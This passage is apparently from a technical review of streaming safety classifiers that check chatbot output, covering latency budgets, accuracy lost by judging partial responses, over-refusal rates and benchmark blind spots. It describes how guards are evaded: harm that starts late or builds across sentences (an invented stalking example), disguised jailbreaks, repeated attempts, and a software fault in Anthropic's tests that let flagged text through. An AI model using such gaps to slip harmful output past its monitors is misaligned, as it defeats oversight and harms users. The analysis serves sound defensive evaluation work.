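Suppose the network trip takes 50 milliseconds and the guard is the largest StreamGuard model, which takes 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. Each token's verdict then arrives after 59.5 milliseconds. By the formula above, two extra tokens reach the user if the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, and six if it is as fast as Llama 3 8B. The guard does not fall further behind, though, because several tokens can be in transit at once.

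Queues can add much more. When a guard serves many conversations, a request may have to wait for others to finish. In the simplest textbook model, where requests arrive at random and their processing times also vary randomly, the average time including the wait is

total time = processing time / (1 − utilization)

Utilization is the share of time that the guard is busy. A check that needs 36 milliseconds by itself, as SentGuard's does, would take:

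| Utilization | Average time including the wait |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36 ms |
| 50% | 72 ms |
| 80% | 180 ms |
| 95% | 720 ms |

Tests with one request at a time correspond to the first row. The same guard could add a delay 20 times as long if an operator keeps its processors almost fully busy to save money.

Batching shortens queues by processing several requests together. Graphics processors handle batches efficiently, so the server completes more checks per second, but each request may have to wait for the batch to fill and for the longest text in it to be processed. PGuard's tests included batches of eight requests, while a large service may process hundreds at a time.

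Stopping an answer also takes time after a classifier flags it. During attack tests on Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues traced the success to a fault in the surrounding software, which measuring the classifier alone would not have revealed. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged harmful content, or about 2.6 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

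### A budget for a voice assistant

Voice assistants have the least time to respond, because a pause that a reader barely notices is obvious on a phone call. In many of them, one model turns the user's speech into text, a chatbot writes an answer, and another model turns the answer into speech.

This budget is for a chatbot that takes 0.3 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second. The times for speech recognition, the prompt check and speech synthesis are assumed, and the response check takes about as long as SentGuard's. Speech synthesis starts after five tokens if there is no guard, but otherwise waits until the 20-token first sentence has passed the response check.

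| Stage | Duration | Finished without guards | Finished with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 0.30 s | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Prompt check | 0.05 s | | 0.35 s |
| First token | 0.30 s | 0.60 s | 0.65 s |
| Enough text for speech | 0.08 s or 0.38 s | 0.68 s | 1.03 s |
| Response check | 0.04 s | | 1.07 s |
| First sound | 0.15 s | 0.83 s | 1.22 s |

The guards delay the first sound by 0.39 seconds. The two checks take 0.09 seconds, and the other 0.30 seconds is spent waiting for the sentence to end. Some speech models need a complete sentence anyway to get the intonation right, and with those models the guards add only 0.09 seconds.

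The operator can shorten the delay in two ways. One is to run the prompt check at the same time as the main model, which Artificial Analysis notes is often possible. The check then adds no delay if it finishes before the first token. The other is to check a shorter first piece of text. With both changes and a first piece of ten tokens, the first sound comes after 0.97 seconds, only 0.14 seconds later than without guards. Even if the response check took 2.4 times as long as usual, it would delay the first sound by less than another 0.06 seconds.

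Checking the full response before any speech would make the delay much longer. The chatbot would finish its 300 tokens after about 6.6 seconds, and the user would hear nothing for about 7 seconds.

### Later sentences have time to spare

After the first words, speech is so slow that the guard has plenty of time. The chatbot writes 300 tokens, or about 225 words, in 6 seconds. At 150 words a minute, speaking them takes 90 seconds. Each token thus takes 0.02 seconds to write and 0.3 seconds to say, and the text gets another 0.28 seconds ahead of the voice with every token. If the first token appears at time F and the first sound at time A, the gap between writing token n and saying it is

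gap = (A − F) + 0.28 × (n − 1)

In the faster version of the budget, F is 0.60 and A is 0.97, so the gap is 3.2 seconds at token 11 and 16.9 seconds at token 60.

The pieces of text can therefore grow quickly. The first ten tokens take 3 seconds to say, and by then the chatbot has written more than 150 others. The guard could check ten tokens, then the next 150, then the remaining 140, without the voice ever having to pause. Three checks per answer would also give fewer chances of a false alarm than 15 sentence checks. The voice wouldn't reach the last piece until about 49 seconds after the user stopped speaking, so even a guard that reasons for several seconds could check it in time.

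A full-response check also becomes useful if it runs while the user is listening. In the example from the start, the unsafe content begins at token 60 and the check takes 0.2 seconds. On a screen, the user has the whole answer before the verdict. In the voice version, the verdict comes after about 6.8 seconds, when the user has heard about 15 words. The unsafe content would not be spoken for another 12 seconds.

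The beginning of the answer needs a fast check because a listener can hear only about the first 20 tokens before a full-response verdict. Of the 813 unsafe responses that Kavumba and colleagues used to test timing, 91% were unsafe from the first sentence.

Even a slow chatbot has this advantage. Llama 3 70B, at 99.2 milliseconds per token, would take 30 seconds to write the 300 tokens, a third of the speaking time. A chatbot would fall behind the voice only if it wrote fewer than 3.3 tokens a second. But a slow chatbot does delay the first sentence. Llama 3 70B takes 1.9 seconds after the first token to complete a 20-token sentence, compared with 0.19 seconds for Llama 3 8B.

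Very short answers don't benefit from the gap, since the first sentence may be the whole answer. The software must also be able to cancel audio it has already sent to the user's device. If a fault like the one in Anthropic's tests let 128 more tokens through, the assistant would keep talking for 38 seconds after the verdict.

### When no text runs ahead of the sound

Some voice models take in speech and produce speech directly. If such a model generates audio faster than it plays, the software can still check the audio before the user hears it. If the model generates audio only at playback speed, the software has no time to check ahead, so holding back a 15-word sentence for a check would add 6 seconds of silence.

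Some models also produce a transcript, which a text guard can read. OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes output guardrails that check the growing transcript of a live voice session. By default, they run every 100 characters instead of at every word, and the SDK interrupts the response if a guardrail flags a problem.

A check every hundred characters covers about 25 tokens, or 7.5 seconds of speech. If the transcript arrives at 50 tokens a second, a check runs every half second, and most verdicts will come before the user hears the words. The documentation relies on the transcript running ahead of the audio, since speaking usually takes longer than producing the text. If the transcript only kept pace with the voice, up to 7.5 seconds of unsafe speech could play before the next check began. A text guard also can't judge anything the transcript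 leaves out, such as a threatening tone.

Live video has the same problem, because it has no text ahead of it. Runway, a company that makes video generators, normally checks a finished video before showing it. For video that appears while the model is still generating it, the company designed a faster system, which McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes:

1. A classifier checks the user's prompt and any image or video that comes with it.
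2. If the input passes, the user starts to see the video, and the software sends frames from it to a second check.
3. If that check finds prohibited content, the software halts the stream.
4. Before the user can download or share the result, a final check looks at the whole video, because a frame that seems harmless alone may not be harmless in context.

The frame check uses CoPE-B, a classifier from Zentropi. It is about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model because it uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters in each run, but the hardware still has to store all of them.

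A check takes less than half a second on average. McDowell gives two figures for the resulting exposure, less than a second and less than half a second. The longer figure seems safer for planning, because half a second is an average for the check alone, and a bad frame may appear just after the software has sent the previous one.

In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most problematic content, but borderline inputs sometimes got through and briefly showed prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell does not report how often this happened. Runway described the system before releasing the video models it was preparing.

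Half a second would also be short enough for speech, since an assistant says only one or two words in that time. But a guard usually needs most of a sentence to recognize a dangerous instruction, while it can recognize a prohibited image from a single frame. With a model that speaks directly, users would therefore hear more of the instruction before the guard has enough words to judge it than they would while the classifier runs.

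## How much accuracy is lost by judging before the end?

Guards that classify a response before it ends are usually somewhat less accurate than guards that classify the whole response. In published tests, a guard trained to judge partial responses typically scores up to four F1 points lower than a comparable full-response guard. A guard trained only on complete responses can lose about 20 points when it is run on partial ones.

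Part of the gap may have nothing to do with missing text. A streaming guard is often a different network with different training, so it might score lower even on a complete response. One more measurement can separate the two costs, namely the streaming guard's verdict at the last token, when it has read everything:

total gap = (F_full − F_last) + (F_last − F_stream)

F_full is the full-response guard's F1. F_last is the streaming guard's F1 when only its verdict at the last token counts, and F_stream is its F1 when a flag at any point can stop the response. If the three scores were 85, 84 and 81, the change of network would account for 1 point of the 4-point gap between F_full and F_stream, and early judgment would account for the other 3.

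Missing text mainly causes false alarms, such as stopping an answer about preventing overdoses too soon. It can also delay the detection of harm. But it can't by itself make a guard miss a harmful response completely, because a guard that has flagged nothing continues to the last token, where it has the same text as a full-response guard. Complete misses come from a weaker classifier, a high threshold or a stop rule that requires several flags. Raising the threshold to prevent premature stops also makes the guard miss more harmful responses.

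### The same classifier on complete and partial responses

Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on complete responses from FineHarm and then ran them on growing prefixes. They also trained three versions of SCM, their streaming monitor, on word labels. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Base model | Full-response classifier, complete text | Same classifier, prefixes | SCM, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
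| ModernBERT, 0.4B | 96.44 | 93.21 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The full-response classifiers lost between 3.2 and 14.2 points when they judged prefixes. Their weights did not change, so the whole loss comes from judging early and often. For the two larger Qwen models, the loss consists entirely of false alarms, because they caught more harmful responses on prefixes than on complete text (98.7% compared with 98.3% for the 1.5B model, and 98.4% compared with 92.3% for the 7B model).

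The 0.5B model also missed more harmful responses (9.4% instead of 5.5%), probably because the stop rule could require up to ten flags. A classifier that recognizes harm only near the end of a response may run out of tokens before it raises that many.

Training the 0.5B and 1.5B models to judge prefixes removed nearly all of the loss. The test set has about 2,900 responses, so the remaining gaps of 0.10 and 0.28 points amount to roughly three and eight responses, too few to distinguish from chance. The word labels were not enough by themselves. The 1.5B version of SCM scored 92.53, 5.7 points below the full-response classifier, when it was trained without the loss term that ties the token scores to the verdict on the whole response.

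At 7B, SCM scored 4.7 points higher than the full-response classifier, but this is weak evidence that a guard judges better with less text. The 7B full-response classifier scored below both smaller Qwen classifiers, which suggests that something went wrong in its training. The 1.5B full-response classifier scored higher than every version of SCM.

FineHarm may also be too easy to reveal a large gap, since its construction probably removed many borderline responses. *PGuard* reports that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 1.2 points lower than the full-response version on FineHarm, but 15.2 points lower on S-Eval, another safety benchmark. SCM had an F1 of 97.3 on FineHarm but averaged 78.2 over eight datasets. SCM's near-zero gap may therefore not hold on harder material.

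### Full-response guards at every sentence

Yu and colleagues ran several full-response guards at the end of every sentence and compared them with SentGuard. They report F1 only for complete responses, but their other results nearly determine the F1 on prefixes. On XSTest, for example, SentGuard caught all 78 unsafe responses within six sentences and wrongly flagged 17 of 368 safe ones at some point, which gives

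F1 = 2 × 78 / (2 × 78 + 17) = 0.902

On complete responses, its F1 was 0.912, so judging at every sentence cost about one point.

The last column of this table shows the same calculation for StreamSafe, the team's own dataset. Some entries are ranges because the published detection rates stop at the sixth sentence.

| Guard | F1, complete responses | Safe responses flagged at any sentence | F1 if any sentence can trigger a stop |
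|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, 4B | 98.7 | 4.8% | 97 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 95.3 | 45.4% | 75–77 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 95.4 | 45.2% | 74–77 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 91.8 | 59.4% | 66–72 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | Not reported | 12.6% | 88–92 |

WildGuard had an F1 of 95.4 when run on complete responses, so it can have flagged at most about 8% of the safe ones. Running it at every sentence raised that share to 45%.

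StreamSafe's test responses include the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A model may discuss a dangerous request at length before it declines, and a prefix that ends partway through this discussion can look harmful. On XSTest, which has no such reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Gen's F1 fell much less, from 92.3 to 88 or 89.

SentGuard lost only about two points on StreamSafe, perhaps because it was trained on prefixes as well as complete conversations. Kelp, the add-on with its own memory of the response, also lost only two points when any token could trigger a flag. These are the cleanest available measurements of the accuracy lost by judging early, because each compares early and final judgments from the same trained network. The SentGuard figure is somewhat uncertain because Yu and colleagues counted the model's middle label, "uncertain", as unsafe in the streaming tests but do not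 specify how they counted it for complete responses.

### Qwen3Guard's two versions

The table compares Qwen3Guard's full-response and streaming versions at the same size, but they also differ in how they give a verdict and in their training labels. It shows average F1 for the full-response version first, then the streaming version. All the figures derive from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Kavumba et al. and Lenin et al. collected the English averages.

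| Test | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English responses | 81.3 and 78.8 | 83.6 and 81.0 | 83.6 and 80.4 |
| Chinese responses | 84.9 and 81.9 | 87.3 and 84.9 | 87.1 and 85.0 |
| Responses in 17 languages | 74.2 and 70.6 | 78.1 and 75.5 | 77.6 and 75.8 |
| English prompts | 84.7 and 84.7 | 85.6 and 86.2 | 86.2 and 86.7 |

The streaming version scores 1.8 to 3.6 points lower on responses. The Qwen Team attributes the gap to partial context and to a classification head that must work under strict time limits.

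The last row helps separate these two explanations. Both versions read the complete prompt before judging it, so a difference there cannot come from missing text. On English prompts, the streaming version does as well as the full-response version or slightly better, which suggests that the classification head itself loses little accuracy. *PGuard* reports a similar pattern for the 8B models, with the streaming version 2.0 points ahead on prompts and 3.6 points behind on responses.

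Other results on prompts make this less certain. The English averages count every "controversial" verdict as unsafe. When the Qwen Team instead counted these verdicts as either safe or unsafe, whichever scored better on each dataset, the streaming version scored 0.2 to 1.8 points lower on English prompts. On a set of toxic prompts in about 40 languages, the smallest streaming model scored 10.4 points lower than its full-response counterpart, although both had the complete text. For small models working in many languages, a good part of the gap may therefore come from the network and its training.

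### How much of the gap is a different threshold?

In the tests by PGuard's developers, the 8B full-response version averaged 86.6 on responses and the streaming version 83.0. The streaming version also raised fewer false alarms:

| Harmless responses | Flagged by the full-response version | Flagged by the streaming version |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal tests, average | 1.63% | 0.45% |
| Everyday instructions (Alpaca) | 0.46% | 0.12% |
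| Real conversations (WildChat) | 3.94% | 1.94% |

This is surprising for a guard that gives a verdict at every token. The streaming version seems to require stronger evidence before it flags a response, partly because two tokens in a row have to be judged unsafe. Its lower F1 is therefore probably due to more unsafe responses that it fails to flag, which can't be explained only by the text it hasn't seen yet.

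A different threshold alone could produce a gap of this size, even if the two guards were equally good at telling safe from unsafe text. Suppose a test has 500 unsafe and 500 safe responses. At one threshold, a guard catches 435 unsafe responses and wrongly flags 8 safe ones, for an F1 of 92.3. At a higher threshold, the same guard catches 400 and wrongly flags 2, for an F1 of 88.7, which is 3.6 points lower.

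These numbers are invented, and nobody has published a comparison of the two versions at equal false positive rates. Lowering the streaming version's threshold would catch some of the responses it misses, but it might catch only a few more before it raised as many false alarms as the full-response version.

The gap also varied widely between datasets, so a gap measured on one is a poor guide to the gap on another. In the same tests, the streaming version scored 15.2 points lower on S-Eval and 12.1 points lower on Qwen3Guard's own test set. Over the other six datasets, the average gap was only 0.2 points. On XSTest the streaming version was 6.3 points ahead, but in the Qwen Team's own results it was 4.6 points behind. The 8B full-response version's SafeRLHF score also differed, at 70.5 in the Qwen Team's results and 90.9 in PGuard's, so the two teams apparently used different selections of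 responses under the same dataset names.

On reasoning traces, the 4B streaming version scored 85.4 and the 4B full-response version 84.0. The full-response version scored higher at the other two sizes, by 2.0 points at 0.6B and 0.4 at 8B. A guard that judges a long trace only at the end may give too little weight to a harmful passage in the middle, especially if the trace ends harmlessly. A guard that judges at every token can flag the passage when it appears, which may offset some of the accuracy it loses by judging early.

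### How soon the flags come

A streaming guard with a good F1 score could still flag most responses near the end, so several teams also measured when the flags come:

| System | Result | Responses counted |
|---|---|---|
| SCM | Stops after 18% of the response on average | Those it stopped |
| PGuard | First flag in the first tenth of the response in 86.3% of cases, in the first fifth in 92.3% | Unsafe ones it detected |
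| SentGuard | First flag at sentence 1.7 on average | Unsafe ones it detected |
| SentGuard | Flag within two sentences in 90.5% of cases | All unsafe ones |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% on time, 2.5% late, 4.9% missed | All 813 unsafe ones |

The figures for SCM and PGuard leave out misses because a response that a guard never flags has no stopping position to average. SCM's three versions caught 95–98% of FineHarm's harmful responses, so counting each miss as a response read to the end would raise the average stopping position only from 18% to 20–22% of the response. PGuard's developers do not report what share of unsafe responses it detected in this test. If it detected 80%, for example, it would have flagged only 69% of all unsafe responses within their first tenth.

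Leaving out misses can also hide the difference between two guards. Of the 813 unsafe responses in the Qwen Team's timing test, the 8B StreamGuard caught 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, compared with 89.9% for the 8B Qwen3Guard-Stream. Among the responses that each guard caught at all, the shares caught by that point were 97.4% and 97.6%. StreamGuard's advantage comes almost entirely from missing fewer responses, so a test that counted only detected cases would not have shown it.

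The percentage of a response read before the first flag depends heavily on the response's length. SentGuard read 26.7% of the average unsafe response in BeaverTails before its first flag, but only 4.7% in WildGuardTest. The token savings Yu and colleagues report imply average lengths of about 87 and 473 tokens, so SentGuard stopped after roughly 22 or 23 tokens in both datasets. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so SCM's 18% is around 75 words, or two seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

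Measuring a flag's timing from the start of the response is also misleading if the harm begins later. A flag at token 90 of a 1,000-token response falls in the first tenth, but it comes 40 tokens late if the harm begins at token 50. A premature flag can look like excellent timing. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on responses that turn harmful partway through, and its median first flag came 40 tokens before the onset of harm. This version mostly judged the prompt, so its early flags were not evidence that it had detected harm in the response. In a later version, 37% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens.

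StreamGuard's test avoids part of this problem by comparing each flag with the first unsafe sentence, but Kavumba and colleagues also count flags before that sentence as on time. The Qwen Team counted only flags inside the sentence, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's flag fell there in 86.0% of cases. The 813 responses are all unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything at the first token would always be on time under Kavumba and colleagues' definition. The timing figures should therefore be reported with a false positive rate.

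Detection comes later when a response includes reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 such responses. The delay matters less if the operator hides the reasoning from the user and checks it only for early warning.

Training SentGuard on prefixes raised its share of early catches and moved its average first flag on WildGuardTest from sentence 8.9 to sentence 2.6. Yu and colleagues argue that this reflects more than a lower threshold, because the guard trained on prefixes also catches more unsafe responses at later sentences than the version trained only on complete conversations. But a lower threshold would also catch more unsafe responses at every sentence, and they do not report false positives for that version.

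### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The measured gaps range from a small gain to a loss of more than 20 points, depending largely on what else changed between the two tests:

| Study and guard | F1, complete response | F1, streaming | Gap | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5 classifiers | 92.75–98.19 | 78.60–88.77 | 7.0–14.2 | None |
| Li and colleagues, SCM 0.5B | 95.74 | 95.64 | 0.1 | Labels and loss |
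| Li and colleagues, SCM 1.5B | 98.19 | 97.91 | 0.3 | Labels and loss |
| Li and colleagues, SCM 7B | 92.75 | 97.45 | −4.7 | Labels, loss and a weak full-response classifier |
| Yu and colleagues, WildGuard on StreamSafe | 95.4 | 74–77 | 18–22 | None |
| Yu and colleagues, SentGuard on StreamSafe | 98.7 | 97 | 2 | Possibly the reading of "uncertain" |
| Kelp, WildGuard prompts | 85 | 83 | 2 | None |
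| Kavumba and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.6 | 81.0 | 2.6 | Labels, form of verdict and threshold |
| Kavumba and colleagues, Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.6 | 80.4 | 3.2 | Labels, form of verdict and threshold |
| *PGuard*, Qwen3Guard 8B | 86.6 | 83.0 | 3.6 | Labels, form of verdict and threshold |

The table omits HaloGuard 2.0 because Lenin and colleagues don't report their own network's verdicts on complete responses. Its streaming F1 matches that of the larger full-response Qwen3Guard models, but better training data could have offset any accuracy lost by judging early.

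A fair test would run one trained guard on one set of responses and record its verdicts both at the last token and under the stop rule. A causal guard can produce both in a single run. To measure how much accuracy a guard loses by being trained to judge prefixes, the developers would also need a full-response guard with the same base model, size and training responses.

Each guard's threshold should then be set so that all of them wrongly flag the same share of safe responses, say 1%. For the streaming guard, a safe response must count as wrongly flagged if the guard flags it at any point. The difference in recall would be the additional share of harmful responses the operator misses in exchange for an earlier verdict.

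The results depend on the test responses as much as on the settings. Most responses in the Qwen Team's timing test are unsafe from the first sentence, so a guard rarely has to judge a long harmless opening. A better test would include many responses that turn harmful late, each paired with a safe response with the same opening. It would measure delay in tokens from where the harm starts, and separately report misses and flags raised before that point.

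## Which errors do the benchmarks hide?

An operator's traffic can differ from a benchmark in language, type of harm, where the harm begins, and how hard people try to get past the guard. A guard may handle some of this traffic badly and still have a high average score, because the benchmark contains few similar examples.

### Harm that starts late

Kavumba and colleagues point out that 91% of the 813 unsafe responses in the Qwen Team's timing test become unsafe in their first sentence. A guard that flagged every response at its first token would therefore have flagged the right sentence 91% of the time, compared with 86% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

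Only about 73 of the 813 responses turn unsafe later. The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped about 60 of the total too late or not at all. If those failures were spread evenly, about five would be among the 73. If they were all among the 73, StreamGuard would have failed on 82% of the responses that turn unsafe later, with the same overall score. Kavumba and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately.

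Two invented responses show why late harm is harder to catch. One answers a request for a threatening message, and the other answers a request to summarize a woman's public posts:

| Sentence | Threatening message | Text so far | Summary of posts | Text so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "You should be scared to go home, Anna." | Unsafe | "Anna teaches a class on Tuesday evenings." | Safe |
| 2 | "I know which door you use." | Unsafe | "She walks home through the park at about nine." | Safe |
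| 3 | "Nobody will hear you." | Unsafe | "Her flatmate is away this week." | Debatable |
| 4 | "See you soon." | Unsafe | "Tuesday would be the best night to wait for her there." | Unsafe |

A guard could catch the threat from the prompt or the first sentence. In the summary, the prompt is ordinary and each sentence could be harmless by itself. Even the last one might come from somebody planning a surprise, so the guard has to combine the sentences to recognize a plan for stalking. Annotators could also disagree about whether the harm begins at the third or fourth sentence. The Qwen Team removed responses on which its annotators disagreed, so its test probably contains few cases like this.

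Training data can have the same bias, as the first-round data for HaloGuard 2.0 did. Lenin and colleagues measured an F1 of 72.8 for that version over six standard sets of responses, although it based its classifications mostly on the prompt. A guard can evidently score fairly well on those sets while making little use of the response.

Some early flags are premature. In *NExT-Guard*'s test, people marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM tended to flag responses before the marked content appeared, while NExT-Guard's flags had roughly the same distribution as the marks. The test used responses whose unsafe passage was easy to locate. It also compared distributions, so a guard could match the marks overall while flagging some responses too early and others too late.

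A rule that needs ten flagged tokens can never stop a nine-token response, however dangerous it is. Lenin and colleagues point out that this failure has little effect on average F1 because most test sets contain few such responses. Their own rule stops a response at a single token that scores at least 0.975, or at two consecutive tokens that each score at least 0.70, so it can catch a one-word answer without stopping at every moderately high score.

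### Results on other developers' data

SCM, the streaming monitor that Li and colleagues trained on FineHarm, scores much lower on other data. *PGuard* gives these response F1 scores for the 7-billion-parameter version and two other guards:

| Responses from | SCM, 7B | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | YuFeng-XGuard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.950 |
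| Qwen3Guard's test set | 0.868 | 0.803 | 0.907 |
| BeaverTails | 0.796 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.777 | 0.827 | 0.802 |
| WildGuard | 0.703 | 0.746 | 0.782 |
| S-Eval | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.910 |
| XSTest | 0.590 | 0.890 | 0.885 |
| Average | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.881 |

SCM's average over the seven other sets is 22 points below its FineHarm score. The other two guards also do best on FineHarm, by 15 and 10 points, so FineHarm's easiness probably explains much of SCM's drop. A more worrying problem is that similar FineHarm scores can hide large differences in false positives. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream are only 1.3 points apart on FineHarm, but SCM wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless responses in two over-refusal tests, compared with 0.45% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. On real conversations from WildChat, SCM flagged 9.1% of harmless responses, nearly five times Qwen3Guard-Stream's 1.9%.

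Some transfer failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, some benchmark makers let a borderline prompt through on the assumption that the chatbot will answer it safely, while others flag it before the chatbot sees it. The Qwen Team found more of this inconsistency in prompt datasets than in response datasets. A low score on someone else's data may therefore mean that the guard follows a different policy, and an operator has to read some of the disputed cases to find out.

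### Specialized knowledge

Average scores can also hide weaknesses in the subjects where a miss could do the most damage. PGuard's developers tested the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard on prompts about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological and other scientific hazards. These are the average F1 scores for the three benchmarks they used:

| Prompts from | Streaming version | Full-response version |
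|---|---|---|
| WMDP (3 subjects) | 0.116 | 0.235 |
| CyberSecEval 3 (3 subjects) | 0.717 | 0.818 |
| SOSBench (6 subjects) | 0.845 | 0.949 |
| Average over the 12 subjects | 0.631 | 0.738 |

Both versions read the whole prompt, so missing text cannot explain the gap of almost 11 points. On ordinary prompts, the streaming version did slightly better.

A stricter threshold for flagging could explain part of the gap, since the streaming version also flagged fewer harmless prompts in the over-refusal tests (7.5% compared with 10.3%). The instructions may also matter, because the full-response version receives written definitions of the harm categories with every case, while the streaming version relies on its training. No published test separates these explanations.

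WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, but the very low scores on it need careful interpretation. Many of its questions read like ordinary science exam questions, and some operators would want a guard to allow them. The streaming version scored 0.036 on biology, which means it caught fewer than 2% of the questions if all of them count as unsafe.

Better training can help without causing more false alarms. The running-average version of PGuard on Qwen3-8B scored 0.747 on the same prompts and flagged 6.1% of the harmless ones, fewer than Qwen3Guard-Stream. The best version scored 0.833 but flagged 16.1% of the harmless prompts. All these scores are for prompts, so they don't show how well a guard would recognize hazardous detail in an answer.

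### FreoStream's charge against streaming guards

Wang and colleagues argue that judging without the later text causes two kinds of error. Streaming guards stop sensitive but harmless answers, and they miss harm that a jailbreak has disguised, because the intent becomes clear only in context. Their own results support the first claim better than the second:

| Guard | Harmless requests refused, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Harmless requests refused, DeepSeek-R1 | Attacks that succeeded, DeepSeek-R1 |
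|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B, complete responses | 17.1% | 30.3% | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 11.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 15.9% |
| FreoStream, 0.6B | 7.2% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 6.4% |

The small streaming guard refused more harmless requests than the full-response guard of the same size, but it also let through far fewer attacks. It seems to flag more content overall, harmful or harmless, because lack of context alone would not produce that pattern.

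The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on the test. In PGuard's tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 0.13% of the responses from OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues report 22.7% on a harder subset of that benchmark. They generated new answers with GPT-4o and removed plain refusals, which a guard rarely has reason to flag. On XSTest, the same guard's false positive rate was 0.76% in PGuard's tests and 4.6% in tests by Kavumba and colleagues.

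FreoStream reduces over-refusal with its second pass, which has to confirm each stop. The better defense against jailbreaks comes from a change in how the team trains the streaming guard. At each training step, g_s is the change to the weights that ordinary streaming examples call for, and g_r is the change that the reasoning examples call for. The team keeps only the part of g_r that lies along g_s:

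update = g_s + c × g_s, where c = (g_r · g_s) / |g_s|²

For example, if g_s is (1, 0) and g_r is (3, 4), c is 3 and the update is (4, 0). The update always lies along g_s, so the reasoning examples can only rescale a training step. The gain may therefore come mainly from extra training on 6,240 responses that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream had labeled. Wang and colleagues do not report the results of that training alone.

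The test also overlaps with the training data, which includes examples of two of the four kinds of attack and examples from the benchmark behind one of the four over-refusal tests. This overlap doesn't explain all of the improvement. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, the refusal rate on the other three over-refusal tests fell from 21.2% to 5.7%, and the success rate of the other two kinds of attack fell from 20.2% to 14.9%.

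The second pass makes the guard slower to stop a response. Wang and colleagues found that the total running time was similar to the original guard's. But if the second pass wrote its full 1,024 tokens at 4.3 milliseconds each, the speed of the StreamGuard model of the same size, it would take 4.4 seconds. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second would produce another 220 tokens in that time. The operator can hold them back, but then every false alarm pauses the output for several seconds.

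### Other languages and longer conversations

A multilingual average can hide poor results in less common languages. On toxic prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model has an F1 of 91.1 in English but averages 61.5 across 30 less common languages. For the largest model, the figures are 92.6 and 81.9. The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages, but the multilingual response test covers only 17.

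Translated tests may overstate a guard's accuracy on original text. Three of the four Chinese response sets in the Qwen Team's evaluation are English sets that the team translated with its own system, Qwen-MT. The team also used Qwen-MT to translate training data into 15 languages, so its guard may be more accurate on such translated text than on the slang and indirect phrasing of native speakers. Yu and colleagues warn that training data with an uneven mix of topics, demographic groups or linguistic styles can also make a guard refuse too often.

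Benchmarks usually count errors per answer, but a user's chance of encountering an error grows over a long conversation. If a guard wrongly stops 1% of safe answers and these errors are independent, a user has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful stop in 30 safe answers. Harm can also build up across turns. If the four sentences about Anna came in four separate answers, a guard that received only the latest prompt and response would have no evidence of stalking. Wang and colleagues list real dialogue and longer contexts among the conditions they have yet to test.

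### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures whether a guard can stop known attacks, and some sets are now too easy to measure even that. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, every guard in PGuard's tests had an F1 of at least 0.97. On the jailbreak prompts from S-Eval, the same guards ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. One guard, GradSafe, scored 0.995 on StrongREJECT and 0.383 on S-Eval.

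Video generation has a similar problem. According to *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), a prompt filter that blocked 97.9% of a benchmark's harmful requests blocked only 21.8% of requests that had unsafe intent but didn't name the harm.

An attacker can also keep trying. If a guard catches 98% of the attacks in a fixed test set, someone who makes 50 different attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, although an operator who notices repeated flags from one account can stop the attempts early.

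People who attack the system provide better evidence, as in Anthropic's paid tests of its cascades. Lenin and colleagues attack their prompt guard and response guard together every week and record which guard should have stopped each successful attack. The results still depend on the attackers' skill and can become outdated as soon as the chatbot or the guard changes.

### A later check, better labels and wider tests

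An operator can run a full-response check after the streaming guard has passed an answer. This would give a classifier all four sentences about Anna at once, and the operator could still withdraw the answer or end the conversation. But the check helps only with errors caused by missing text, not with those caused by a guard's lack of specialized knowledge. In FreoStream's tests, the small full-response guard was also weaker against jailbreaks than the streaming one. A different or larger model would be a better second check than a full-response version of the same guard. The second check also has to release the answers that the streaming guard stopped too soon, which it can do only if the operator pauses those answers instead of discarding them.

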